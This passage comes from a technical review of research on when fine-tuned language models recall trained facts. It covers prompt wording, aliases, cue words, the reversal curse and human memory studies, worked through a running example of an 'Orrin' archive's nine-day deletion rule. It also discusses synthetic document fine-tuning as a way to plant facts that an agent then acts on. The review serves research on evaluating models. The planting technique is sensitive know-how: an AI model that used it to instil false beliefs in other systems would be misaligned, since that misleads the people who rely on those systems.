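Articles were the exception, since models trained on question-answer pairs filled gaps in articles better than models trained on articles did. Training on articles also gave low accuracy on every test, which resemblance to the test can't explain. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies suggest one explanation. Like those biographies, an article places a fact after many other facts, while a question-answer pair places it right after the name. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why training on articles worked poorly.

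Reasoning problems remained difficult whatever the training format. Models that could state a fact when asked often failed to use it to solve a problem, even after training on similar problems. Numbers were also harder to learn than other facts. The models usually produced a number of about the right size but the wrong value, such as 912 donors instead of 578. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact like "nine days" for reasons unrelated to the wording, so an experimenter should include some facts without numbers.

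These results don't imply that synthetic document fine-tuning is a poor method. Zhao and colleagues used datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, far less text than the 40,000 documents in Slocum and colleagues' procedure. Those documents also state one fact in many settings, rather than listing many facts about one subject.

Zhao and colleagues test each trained model on different prompts while keeping its training text fixed, so their results bear directly on how the prompt affects performance. But filling a gap in an article and solving a reasoning problem are different tasks, so the lower score on reasoning can't be attributed to the wording.

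### Changing only the prompt

Few experiments keep the training text and the task fixed and reword only the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee's test of invented capitals, with its list entry that never worked, is one example. Berglund and colleagues provide another in a set of additional tests. They took models trained on 300 paraphrases per chatbot, plus the worked examples for three other chatbots, and tried several prompts on them. These are the average accuracies over the seven chatbots for the largest GPT-3 model and the next smaller one:

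| Form of the prompt | Largest GPT-3 | Next smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Same layout as the worked examples in training | 42% | 20% |
| States that Pangolin "is given the input", then leaves space for its reply | 37% | 29% |
| Asks "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 34% | 19% |
| Labels the input, then leaves space after Pangolin's name | 29% | 16% |
| Calls Pangolin as a function in Python code | 19% | 7% |

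The form of the prompt alone changes the largest model's accuracy by a factor of two. That model is slightly more accurate with the layout used in training, but this layout also encourages it to write out the chatbot's description before replying, so familiarity may not be the reason. The smaller model did best with a layout absent from training. Both models did worst with code, which looks least like the descriptions. An example of another chatbot at work, added before the prompt as a hint, cut the largest model's accuracy from 34 to 8 percent for the direct question and from 19 to 5 percent for the code.

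All the prompts in the table contain the chatbot's name, the one word that links them to the descriptions, and they vary the text around the name more than the name itself. Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the second prompt in the table, the largest model always produced the stock phrase that one chatbot gives to every input. It gave about 70 percent of the antonyms and 60 percent of the calling codes, and it never replied in German.

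After training on hundreds of paraphrases of a description, the models had little trouble recalling it when prompted with a new wording, but they still had difficulty acting on it. Even the smallest GPT-3 model came to pass the recall tests, which used 50 prompts that had not appeared in training.

O'Neill and colleagues found something similar after training models on a single statement. One of their facts is that Zorvathine, an invented metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. The question "What is Zorvathine's phase behavior?" shares only the name and the word "is" with that statement. The models answered such questions, and paraphrased questions about what happens below −10 °C, with high accuracy. They often failed when they had to apply the fact, for example to explain how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

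The models often stated the fact without answering the question. They scored 26 to 28 points higher under a lenient standard that accepted such answers than under a strict one. After training on 24 varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. These examples included some consequences of each fact, which might have revealed the answers. But a control with 24 varied questions and restatements, and no worked applications, also cut the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

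Model size may explain why this result differs from Jang, Kim and Lee's complete failures. The smaller Qwen3 model has about ten times as many parameters as theirs. A larger model may be able to answer most direct questions about a single training sentence, while a small model may depend on the sentence's exact form.

The clearest case of shared words deciding the outcome is in *User as Engram* (2026), which describes a method that stores facts about a user as small edits to a component indexed by n-grams. The test covered four facts, with five paraphrased prompts for each. When the method stored each fact under a single phrasing, the right answer came first for half of the paraphrases, ranging from one in five for one fact to four in five for another. The paraphrases that worked were those that ended in the same tokens as the stored phrasing. Storing each fact under all five phrasings made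 every paraphrase work. This method relies on lexical match by design, so the result can't be carried over to ordinary fine-tuning, where the model has other ways to get from a prompt to a fact.

*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) tries to remove lexical match from the test. Each of its 126 direct questions rephrases an original question, sharing no words with it except essential names. A second set of questions requires the model to apply the same facts in a broader context. A correct answer to a direct question is good evidence that the model doesn't need the training wording. But both sets avoid that wording, so comparing them measures the difference between stating a fact and applying it. Measuring how much rewording lowers accuracy would require a third set that repeats the training text.

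### When the prompt uses another name

All the prompts so far included the chatbot's name. Berglund and colleagues also tested prompts without it. They gave each chatbot two aliases and added training documents that linked the aliases to the name. Pangolin, for example, was both the assistant from the fictitious company Latent and the assistant with a 64k context window. ChatGPT wrote 200 of these documents per chatbot, none of which mentioned the chatbot's task. The training data still included the 300 paraphrased descriptions of each task, which did not mention the aliases.

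The test prompt, which shared no keywords with any description of the task, then stated that the AI assistant with a 64k context window "is given the input" and left space for its reply. To reply in German, the model had to connect the alias to Pangolin and Pangolin to German without writing down the steps. Berglund and colleagues had also added worked examples that spelled out this kind of link for the three other chatbots. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9 percent.

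That average comes from very uneven results, with most scores close to zero except on the German task. When the prompt labelled the input and then gave the alias, GPT-3 models replied in German to most inputs. They could hardly have done so without combining the two facts, because nothing else in the prompt suggested German. Yet in the easier experiment, where the prompt named Pangolin, the largest GPT-3 model never replied in German under the "is given the input" wording. The models in the two experiments had different training data, so this isn't a clean comparison of prompts, but it shows that one can conclude little from a zero under a single prompt.

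The alias lowers the lexical match but also adds a reasoning step, so the 9 percent result doesn't show the effect of low lexical match alone. A prompt that kept Pangolin's name but reworded everything else would test the effect of wording by itself.

Later work shows that the extra step is enough to cause most of the failures. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on real biomedical and academic facts that the models didn't know. The models reproduced at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of questions that required combining two of them, such as which drug targets the protein found in embryos, when the question didn't name the protein.

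The same models correctly answered 77 to 98 percent of questions that involved two facts but named both starting points, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. These questions are also easier because the model had already learned the same answer for each drug separately. Still, the difference suggests that models have particular trouble when the name they need is missing from the prompt.

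Dai and colleagues also tested whether the missing information was in the model. They copied the internal representation of the name in the question from one layer to another, adding no outside information. With the best choice of layers, this multiplied accuracy on the chained questions by 2.2 to 6.2. That is an upper limit, because finding the best layers requires knowing the answers. The gain still means that in many cases the model had the second fact in a usable form but did not retrieve it in time.

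For the backup ticket, an alias such as "the Harrow Street depot" is therefore a much more disruptive change than "Orrin's storage for old files". The second phrase keeps the name, which is the most direct cue for recalling the nine days.

### What a word like "Okay" elicits

Some words mean almost nothing but occur often in the training text, the opposite of an alias, which has a clear meaning but shares few words with the facts it should bring out. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied such words in models not yet trained to follow instructions. They supplied the first word or two of the model's response and let it continue. Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42 to 78 percent. A version of the model trained on such problems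 with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75 percent.

"Okay" contains no advice on mathematics. But in the data from a late stage of Olmo's training, it opened about 83 percent of the documents that showed step-by-step reasoning. To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated a tenth of that training stage. In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In another they also put "Okay," in place of the label "Question:" at the start of many short question-answer texts. The table gives the accuracy on the mathematics problems:

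| Opening word supplied | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also put before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

With the original data, the model might continue a response that began with "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, the same opening led the model to solve the given problem, because the training text had made an unrelated word an effective cue. When "Okay" introduced questions in the training text, it lost almost all its effect, and the model tended to write a new question instead of solving the given one.

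The other rows of the table show that a word can bring out a behaviour the model learned mostly with another word of similar function. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 148,600 reasoning documents, yet it worked nearly as well as "Okay" with the original data and after the renaming, and it kept working in the third version, where "Okay" failed. "Okay" also kept working after the renaming had removed it from this stage of training. Both words already tended to lead into deliberation before that stage, so the model probably had an older association to build on.

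"Okay" failed only when it had acquired a new association that competed with the old one. An experimenter who rewords a cue should therefore check what else the new words match in the training text. "Storage for old files" might share few words with the Orrin documents and many with documents about another archive that keeps files for years. If the model ignored the nine days, the competing documents could be the cause. Wang and colleagues' edits changed "Okay" in many documents at once, and a few stray matches would presumably have a much smaller effect.

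Wang and colleagues also edited an instruction in the prompt, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. After retraining, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4 to 16.5 percent, while accuracy with "Think step by step" rose from 12.2 to 14.9 percent. Because both rose, part of the gain may come from a general improvement in the retrained model, but the larger rise for the nonsense phrase suggests that the model also learned the new association.

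These results concern a general way of responding that thousands of documents had paired with the same opening. A single fact about an archive has no such stock phrase attached to it. Wang and colleagues also found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments still show that the wording of training text can determine what a cue elicits, because the edits changed the wording and almost nothing else.

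The effect of a cue also depends on the text around it. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's response, accuracy was about 70 percent. In the third to sixth paragraphs it was 23 to 30 percent, below the 38 percent without the word. Another model, SmolLM3, was trained on data edited so that "Okay" introduced questions when it followed a blank line. Accuracy then fell to 2.4 percent when "Okay" followed a blank line, but was still 25 percent when it followed the marker that opens the model's private reasoning, where the data had not given it that role. Two tickets with the same phrase about Orrin may likewise differ in their effect if the phrase appears in a different place or follows different text.

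## The reversal curse: the same words in the other order

A prompt can concern the same fact as a training sentence, repeat almost all of its words, and still fail to elicit the fact. For example, "Which archive deletes its records after nine days?" may fail because it reverses the order of the Orrin sentence. Models that have seen a fact in only one order usually fail on prompts that reverse it, which is known as the reversal curse.

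### Invented celebrities

The name comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with the chatbot experiments. The researchers had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random. For 30 of these people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

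They fine-tuned GPT-3 on both groups. They also added 30 facts that appeared in both orders, in separate documents, in case these taught the model that such statements can be turned round. Then they tested the one-way facts with ten new prompts each. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
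| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent figure is partly due to exact-match scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

When tested in the trained order, the model supplied the right name almost every time for the description-first facts, even though none of the test prompts had appeared in training. This suggests that a model trained on varied sentences can cope with a new one. The evidence is limited because the prompts mostly reword the sentence around the description ("Hailed as...", "Often referred to as...") rather than the description itself.

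For the name-first facts, prompts in the trained order repeated only the person's name from the training sentence and scored 50 percent. Reversed prompts repeated the whole description, which is more of the training text, but scored zero.

A model could score zero even if it had learned a weak link from the description to the name. Such a link should make the correct name more probable, but not necessarily the model's top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one, in four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each. They found no significant difference in any run, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

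More paraphrases didn't help either. With 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest GPT-3 model named 99.9 percent of the people from their descriptions when the training text also put the description first, but it scored zero in the reverse order. Paraphrasing can teach a model to handle new wording, but if every paraphrase keeps the same order, the model learns the facts only in that order.

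The same models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Given the statement and three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 scored between 97 and 100 percent. Lampinen and colleagues found the same contrast in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored close to 100 percent with the whole dataset in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning on it.

Their test compared the correct name with three wrong ones, so guessing would have scored about 25 percent. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it favored names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. A reversal score near zero can therefore partly reflect competition from other names. Lampinen and colleagues also found above-chance accuracy on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on text saying that eagles have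 wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds.

### Instructions and real families

Order also matters when the model has to follow a trained statement instead of repeating it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions, such as what the model's favourite childhood book was. The instructions read "Answer [question] with [answer]" in one version of the training text and "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" in the other. For 1,000 of the questions, the training text also showed the question followed by its answer.

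The test used the remaining questions, with no instruction in the prompt. Models trained on the question-first version gave the required answer more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 7 percent for those trained on the answer-first version. Berglund and colleagues attribute the lower rate to chance. The two versions contain the same instruction in nearly the same words, and the test prompts were identical.

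Evidence from questions about real people is less controlled. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name them 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parents and asked for the children, it named the celebrity 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The 33 percent figure covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so the two percentages have different denominators. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from identifying private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

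Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. Presumably it did so for some families, which would explain why the model scored 33 percent rather than zero. The gap is smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning first, recalled 82.9 percent of its stored Wikipedia facts in the original order and 74 percent in reverse. The gap nearly closed when the model could reason, and it did not appear on multiple-choice questions. Facts from Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in the other order, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-5 could reverse a fact it had seen in only one order.

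### Why one order does not teach the other

The training loss explains most of this. For the Orrin sentence, it includes the term

−log p(nine | The Orrin archive deletes its records after)

Training on the sentence lowers this term, but the reversed question depends on another probability:

p(Orrin | Which archive deletes its records after nine days?)

The loss has no term for the probability of "Orrin" after a mention of nine days. The sentence's term for "Orrin" is the probability of that name after only the word "The", before the model has read anything about nine days.

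In probability theory the two directions are tied together. If A is the archive and B the period, then

p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

because both sides equal the probability of A and B together. If B becomes much more probable given A, while A and B are about as common as before, then A has to become more probable given B. But a language model computes each probability from the preceding text, and next-token training doesn't force its answers in the two directions to agree. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the reversal curse in these terms, as a failure to learn the same joint distribution when the order of prediction changes. They report that larger models don't solve it.

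Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of this for very simple models. The simplest can be treated as a table with one number for each ordered pair of tokens. The number in row "Orrin" and column "nine" determines how probable "nine" is after "Orrin". Training on that pair raises this number, but the reverse prediction uses the number in row "nine" and column "Orrin", which doesn't change. They showed that the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed pair remains large, even if the model sees all the other pairs in both orders. This matches the finding that the 30 two-way facts didn't help GPT-3.

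*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) suggests why training on a fact in one direction might not help with the other, even though a model shares its weights between tasks. A model processes the words it has read from its lower layers upwards and forms its detailed predictions in the top layers. When "Orrin" is in the text already read, training mainly changes how the lower layers represent it. To produce "Orrin" as an answer, the upper layers must have learned something about it too.

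Grosse and colleagues estimated how much particular training texts contribute to a 52-billion-parameter model's output. For a translation from English into Chinese, a text with English sentences followed by their Chinese translations had an influence of 0.116. When the Chinese came first in each pair, the influence fell to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Chinese sentences alone. The researchers caution that their method estimates the effect of small changes to a finished model, so it could miss ways of generalising across word order that develop during training.

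Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't understand the relation. Someone who has read that A is the father of B needs to know how "father" relates to "son" before they can say who A's son is. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. The text gave the relations both ways for most families, but only one way for the test families. After "A is the father of B", they could ask two questions:

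| Question | Shared words | Shared bigrams | Order | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the son of A?" | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 | As in training | Above 95% |
| "Who is the father of B?" | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | Reversed | About 50% |

The accuracies cover all the family relations of each type, not just fathers and sons. The models did much better on the "son" question, which keeps the order of the training sentence, even though it uses a word absent from that sentence and requires an inference. They had learned what the relations mean but still had difficulty with questions that reversed the order. Their 50 percent accuracy is far above GPT-3's zero, perhaps because they had seen thousands of other families described both ways. For people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in either direction.

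### One stored fact or two

If the missing loss term causes the reversal curse, training that includes it should help. Masked diffusion models, for example, generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. They learn by filling gaps anywhere in a sentence, so they also have to restore the first part from the second. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained one on their dataset of families, its accuracy was about the same in both directions.

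This isn't quite what one would expect from the loss alone. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to restore A from a B that comes later, but in the reversed prompt "B is ___" the B comes earlier. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how the learning carries over in a model with one layer. There, B's contribution to the score of A is a product

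α · Y

where Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is how much attention the gap pays to B. Training strengthens Y, which doesn't depend on position. The reversed prompt can then use the same link, provided that its α is large enough.

The formula distinguishes a reversed fact that is missing from one that is only unreachable. If Y is small, the model hasn't stored the link. If Y is large but α is small, the model has stored the link, but this prompt doesn't reach it. An ordinary left-to-right model trained on "A is B" has the first problem, because its training never strengthens the link from B to A. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the second problem in diffusion models whose weights researchers have edited directly. Such a model can represent the reverse fact, but an edit made for one direction may not take effect when the question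 is asked in the other.

A model that answers in both directions could store the fact once or separately for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of gap-filling training with ordinary next-token training. One used BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a gap. The other used an ordinary left-to-right model (Gemma-3 4B for the natural-language tests) and placed a gapped copy of each sentence before the full sentence. For "A is B", the model might read "___ is B" and then write out "A is B", so it had to predict A after seeing B.

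Next-token training alone scored near zero on reversed questions. The table shows the results for gap-filling on three of their datasets:

| Dataset | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model with gapped copies | Training that never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

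The last column is the strongest evidence for the loss-term explanation. These models were still trained to fill gaps, including gaps where B belonged, but they were never trained to predict A, and they completely lost the ability to reverse.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the internal states that the successful models used to produce answers in each direction. If a model kept one record of each fact, they would expect the states for a fact and its reverse to be more alike than those for unrelated facts. The states for a fact and its reverse were not closely linked in either type of model. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, the classifier mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same thing.

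They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and the two states lead to different answers, so some distance between them is unavoidable. But the conclusion fits Jeon and colleagues' formula, in which the links from A to B and from B to A are different numbers. On this account, a model that has read about Orrin in only one order lacks the entry it needs to answer the reversed question.

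### Creating the reverse link without reversed text

The missing entry doesn't have to come from a sentence in the reverse order. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added training text that seems to contain no information at all. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched couples, using three kinds of line for each:

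| Training question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "The name of Alice's husband is?" (six copies) | Bob |
| "The wife of Alice's husband is?" | Alice |
| "The name of Bob is?" | Bob |

No line in the training data contains Bob's name followed by Alice's. When asked for Bob's wife, the model still answered correctly for about half of the couples, and it did about as well with parents and children. When it was trained only on the ordinary statement that Alice's husband is Bob, it scored zero.

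Their mathematical analysis covers a model with one layer and begins with the same kind of table as before. A reduced version with a single couple shows the idea:

| | Alice in the prompt | Bob in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as the answer | 1 (identity) | x (reverse fact) |
| Bob as the answer | 1 (trained fact) | 1 (identity) |

Many tables would fit the training data. Under the conditions of their proof, gradual training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a table's size that favours simple patterns, such as rows that are multiples of one another. If the data require only the trained fact, that table has a 1 in the fact's cell and zeros elsewhere, including at x. Once the identity lines require the other two 1s, the norm is about 2.24 with x = 0 but exactly 2 with x = 1, so the table with the smallest norm now includes the reverse fact.

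The analysis also assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which it would have to learn in pretraining. The method is fragile in practice. The more obvious line "The name of Alice is? Alice" didn't work at all, and the model tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when single-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10 percent with three-token names.

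Ma and colleagues show that left-to-right models can learn to reverse facts they have read in one order. They don't show that the ordinary fine-tuned model already contained the reverse fact and that a better prompt could have retrieved it. The extra lines changed the weights, and in the one-layer analysis the reverse cells are empty without them. Still, experimenters should be careful about assuming that a fact is one-way just because no document states it backwards, since other documents about the same people or things might create the link.

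### When the prompt lists the possible answers

A model may seem to know the reverse fact when the prompt includes the answer as an option. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities, leaving out those described in both orders. They asked each question openly and with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the models, where guessing among the options would give 25 percent:

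| Order in training | The question supplies | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Scores for the open questions measure how many of the correct answer's words the reply contains.

After name-first training, the models could hardly ever produce a name from a description, but they could usually pick the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned that the name and the description belong together, but have difficulty recalling them in reverse. A simpler explanation is that the model can recall the description that follows each of the four names listed, as in training, and choose the name whose description fits, without ever having to recall a name from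 a description.

The description-first results support the simpler explanation. Here the models recalled almost nothing when given a name, and they chose at random even when the question supplied the description and the right name was among the options. Lin and colleagues found that models tend to start from names when they recall facts about people. Asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, four of the fine-tuned models began it with a name in 70 to 100 percent of cases. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton.

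Training for 20 passes over the data instead of three didn't change this. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people didn't either; it improved the models' answers only about those people.

Both results with options in the table are surprising, but only the failure after description-first training clearly shows a stored fact that the model can't reach. The same models gave the right name from the same description when the question was open, so the link existed, but adding the correct answer to the prompt somehow kept them from using it. Direction can't explain this failure, since the question supplied the description in both cases. The success after name-first training is compatible with a missing reverse link, because the model can choose the right option without one.

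### Reversals in a reworded cue

Someone rewriting the backup ticket can easily reverse the trained order by accident. Suppose the training documents also say that Orrin is the oldest archive in the city, always with the name first, and someone changes the ticket so that the files go to "the city's oldest archive". To apply the nine-day deletion rule, the agent has to get from the description to Orrin, against the trained order, and then from Orrin to the rule. If the agent ignores the rule, the experimenter might blame the unfamiliar wording when the reversed order caused the failure.

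Asking the model directly which archive is the city's oldest would reveal the problem. The experimenter can also count how many training documents put the name first and how many put it last. Among tens of thousands of synthetic documents, some will probably put it last, as in "nine days is all a customer gets at Orrin", so the model may have learned the fact in both orders without anyone planning it.

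A reversed question also needs a single right answer. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit only one person, but more than one archive might delete its records after nine days. A model that answers "Which archive deletes its records after nine days?" with another archive's name may have learned a different fact that is also true. Some statements have no useful reverse. Zhu, Huang and colleagues give the example of "John is tall", from which a model should not learn to say "tall is John".

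## Whether a fact is stored and whether a given prompt can retrieve it

When a model can't say how long Orrin keeps its records, it may never have stored the figure of nine days, or the question may have failed to retrieve it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which. Psychologists studying human memory faced this problem in the 1960s, and addressed it by giving people the same material to learn and changing only the cues at the test. The method suits language models even better, because answering a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so an experimenter can test the same memory with any number of prompts.

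### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions. They played word lists to 929 high school students. In each list, a category name such as "weapons" came before the words in that category, such as "bomb" and "cannon". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. Half of them then wrote down the words they remembered on a sheet that listed the category names, and the other half used a sheet with only numbered lines.

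Students who heard a list of 48 words, each from a different category, recalled about 35 words when given the category names and about 16 without them. Both groups had heard the same recording, so on average they must have stored the same amount, which means the second group had stored many words they couldn't recall unaided. When these students later received the category names, they recalled more words, though still fewer than the students who had the names from the start.

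A category name also makes guessing easier, since somebody who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on a 24-word list where the names had helped relatively little. Students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them, and got 1.7 more correct. According to data on which words people associate with each category, guessing would have made only 0.16 of the 3.1 extra words correct.

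The names helped students recall at least one word from more of the categories. But once a student had recalled one word from a category, the names did not affect how many others the student recalled from it. The students had apparently stored the words in groups, and without a cue they missed whole groups.

Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that what a person recalls with one set of cues doesn't reveal everything in memory. A correct answer that the person couldn't have guessed shows that the fact is stored, but a wrong answer shows only that this cue didn't retrieve it, and another cue might. Failed prompts therefore can't prove that a model has no record of the nine days, although each failure makes a record less likely.

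Which cues work depends on what happened during learning. In later experiments by Tulving and Donald Thomson, people studied each word next to a weakly related one. The weakly related word later worked well as a cue, but a strongly related word that had not been there during learning helped no more than having no cue. According to Tulving and Thomson's 1973 account of this principle, encoding specificity, a cue can work only if the person stored the item in relation to that cue.

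Models often answer reworded questions, so this cannot apply to the literal words of the training text. A learner may store an item in relation to more than the words on the page. A model that represents "storage" and "archive" in similar ways may have stored the nine days in relation to both words.

### A close match and a distinctive one

People often confuse encoding specificity with a stronger claim, that recall improves the more a cue has in common with the original experience. Nairne (2002) argued in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match* that a closer match usually accompanies better recall but doesn't cause it. In his view, a cue works by singling out the target from everything else in memory. Increasing the match can improve recall, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

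Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, state the idea as a formula. For a cue X and stored items E₁ to Eₙ, the probability of retrieving E₁ is

P(E₁ | X) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

where s is the similarity between the cue and an item. A longer cue is better only if it raises the similarity to E₁ by a larger proportion than it raises the total.

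Suppose that the fine-tuning documents describe forty archives, each in a copy of the Orrin sentence with its own name and number of days. With the number of shared words as a crude measure of similarity, the formula gives:

| Cue | Words shared with the Orrin sentence | Words shared with each of the other 39 | Probability of retrieving the Orrin sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orrin" | 1 | 0 | 100% |
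| "the archive deletes its records" | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| "the Orrin archive deletes its records" | 6 | 5 | 3.0% |

By this calculation, the name alone is the best cue, and adding five more words from the training sentence makes it almost useless. A real model wouldn't do so badly on the last cue, because it can give a name more weight than "its". The comparison of the first two cues is more realistic. Dropping the words common to all forty sentences may not hurt retrieval if the prompt keeps the name, but without the name those words can't identify Orrin.

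Poirier and colleagues tested the formula's odder prediction, that a closer match can hurt retrieval. In most of their experiments, people learned four targets, such as nonsense words, each with three cues, such as shapes. Some cues belonged to one target and others to two. People then had to identify a target from one or more of its cues, and adding a cue shared with another target could slow them down. The task was easy enough that people rarely made mistakes, so the experiments measured how quickly they retrieved a target, not whether they could.

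For a trained fact, an experimenter therefore needs to know both the maximum lexical match between the cue and the training text and how many documents about other facts match the cue equally well. Some of the results on wording fit this account. In Wang and colleagues' models, "Okay" stopped eliciting step-by-step reasoning once it also introduced ordinary questions, although all the reasoning documents that opened with it were still in the training data.

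### Cues inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each token gathers information from earlier tokens by a process called attention. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and collects their values in proportion to how well the keys match:

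Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that this process follows encoding specificity, with queries as the retrieval cues, keys as an index of memories, and values as their content.

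Dinh and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct answers, and exchanged parts of the attention calculation between them. When models were given the other prompt's values, they gave that prompt's answer in 50 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. When they were given both its keys and its values, they always did. When they were given only its keys, they rarely gave the other prompt's answer, but they gave the correct answer to their own prompt only about 30 to 40 percent of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare this to forgetting something that is still in memory.

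The comparison is loose because a model computes keys and values from the prompt it is reading. Swapping both for a whole prompt is nearly the same as swapping the prompts themselves, so the result of swapping both is unsurprising. The experiment shows more about how models route information from a prompt than about how they retrieve facts from their weights.

In a second experiment, which deals more directly with memory, Dinh and colleagues collected passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word. They then set the keys of certain words to zero in a few parts of the attention layers, so that the model couldn't find those words there. In most models, removing keywords such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* damaged the continuation more than removing the same number of random words. In Olmo 2, removing keywords throughout the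 attention layers sharply reduced recall of the text, while removing random words had little effect.

This agrees with Nairne as much as with encoding specificity, since "dormouse" identifies a book far better than "said" does. Dinh and colleagues removed cues rather than replacing them with synonyms, and they used famous books rather than facts added by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that a reworded ticket should keep the distinctive word "Orrin", but don't indicate whether "storage" can replace "archive".

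### Facts that models store and can't recall

Calderon and colleagues applied the distinction between stored and accessible facts to 2,150 statements from Wikipedia and 13 models, using only the models' answers. For each question q they collected eight answers and calculated the grade

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

leaving out answers that were too vague to mark. A grade above 0.5 counts as success.

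They call a fact encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks that start from the opening of the article, typically about 100 words. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed at the end. They call a fact known if the model succeeds on all four questions asked without the article, two in each direction. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased as someone might naturally ask it.

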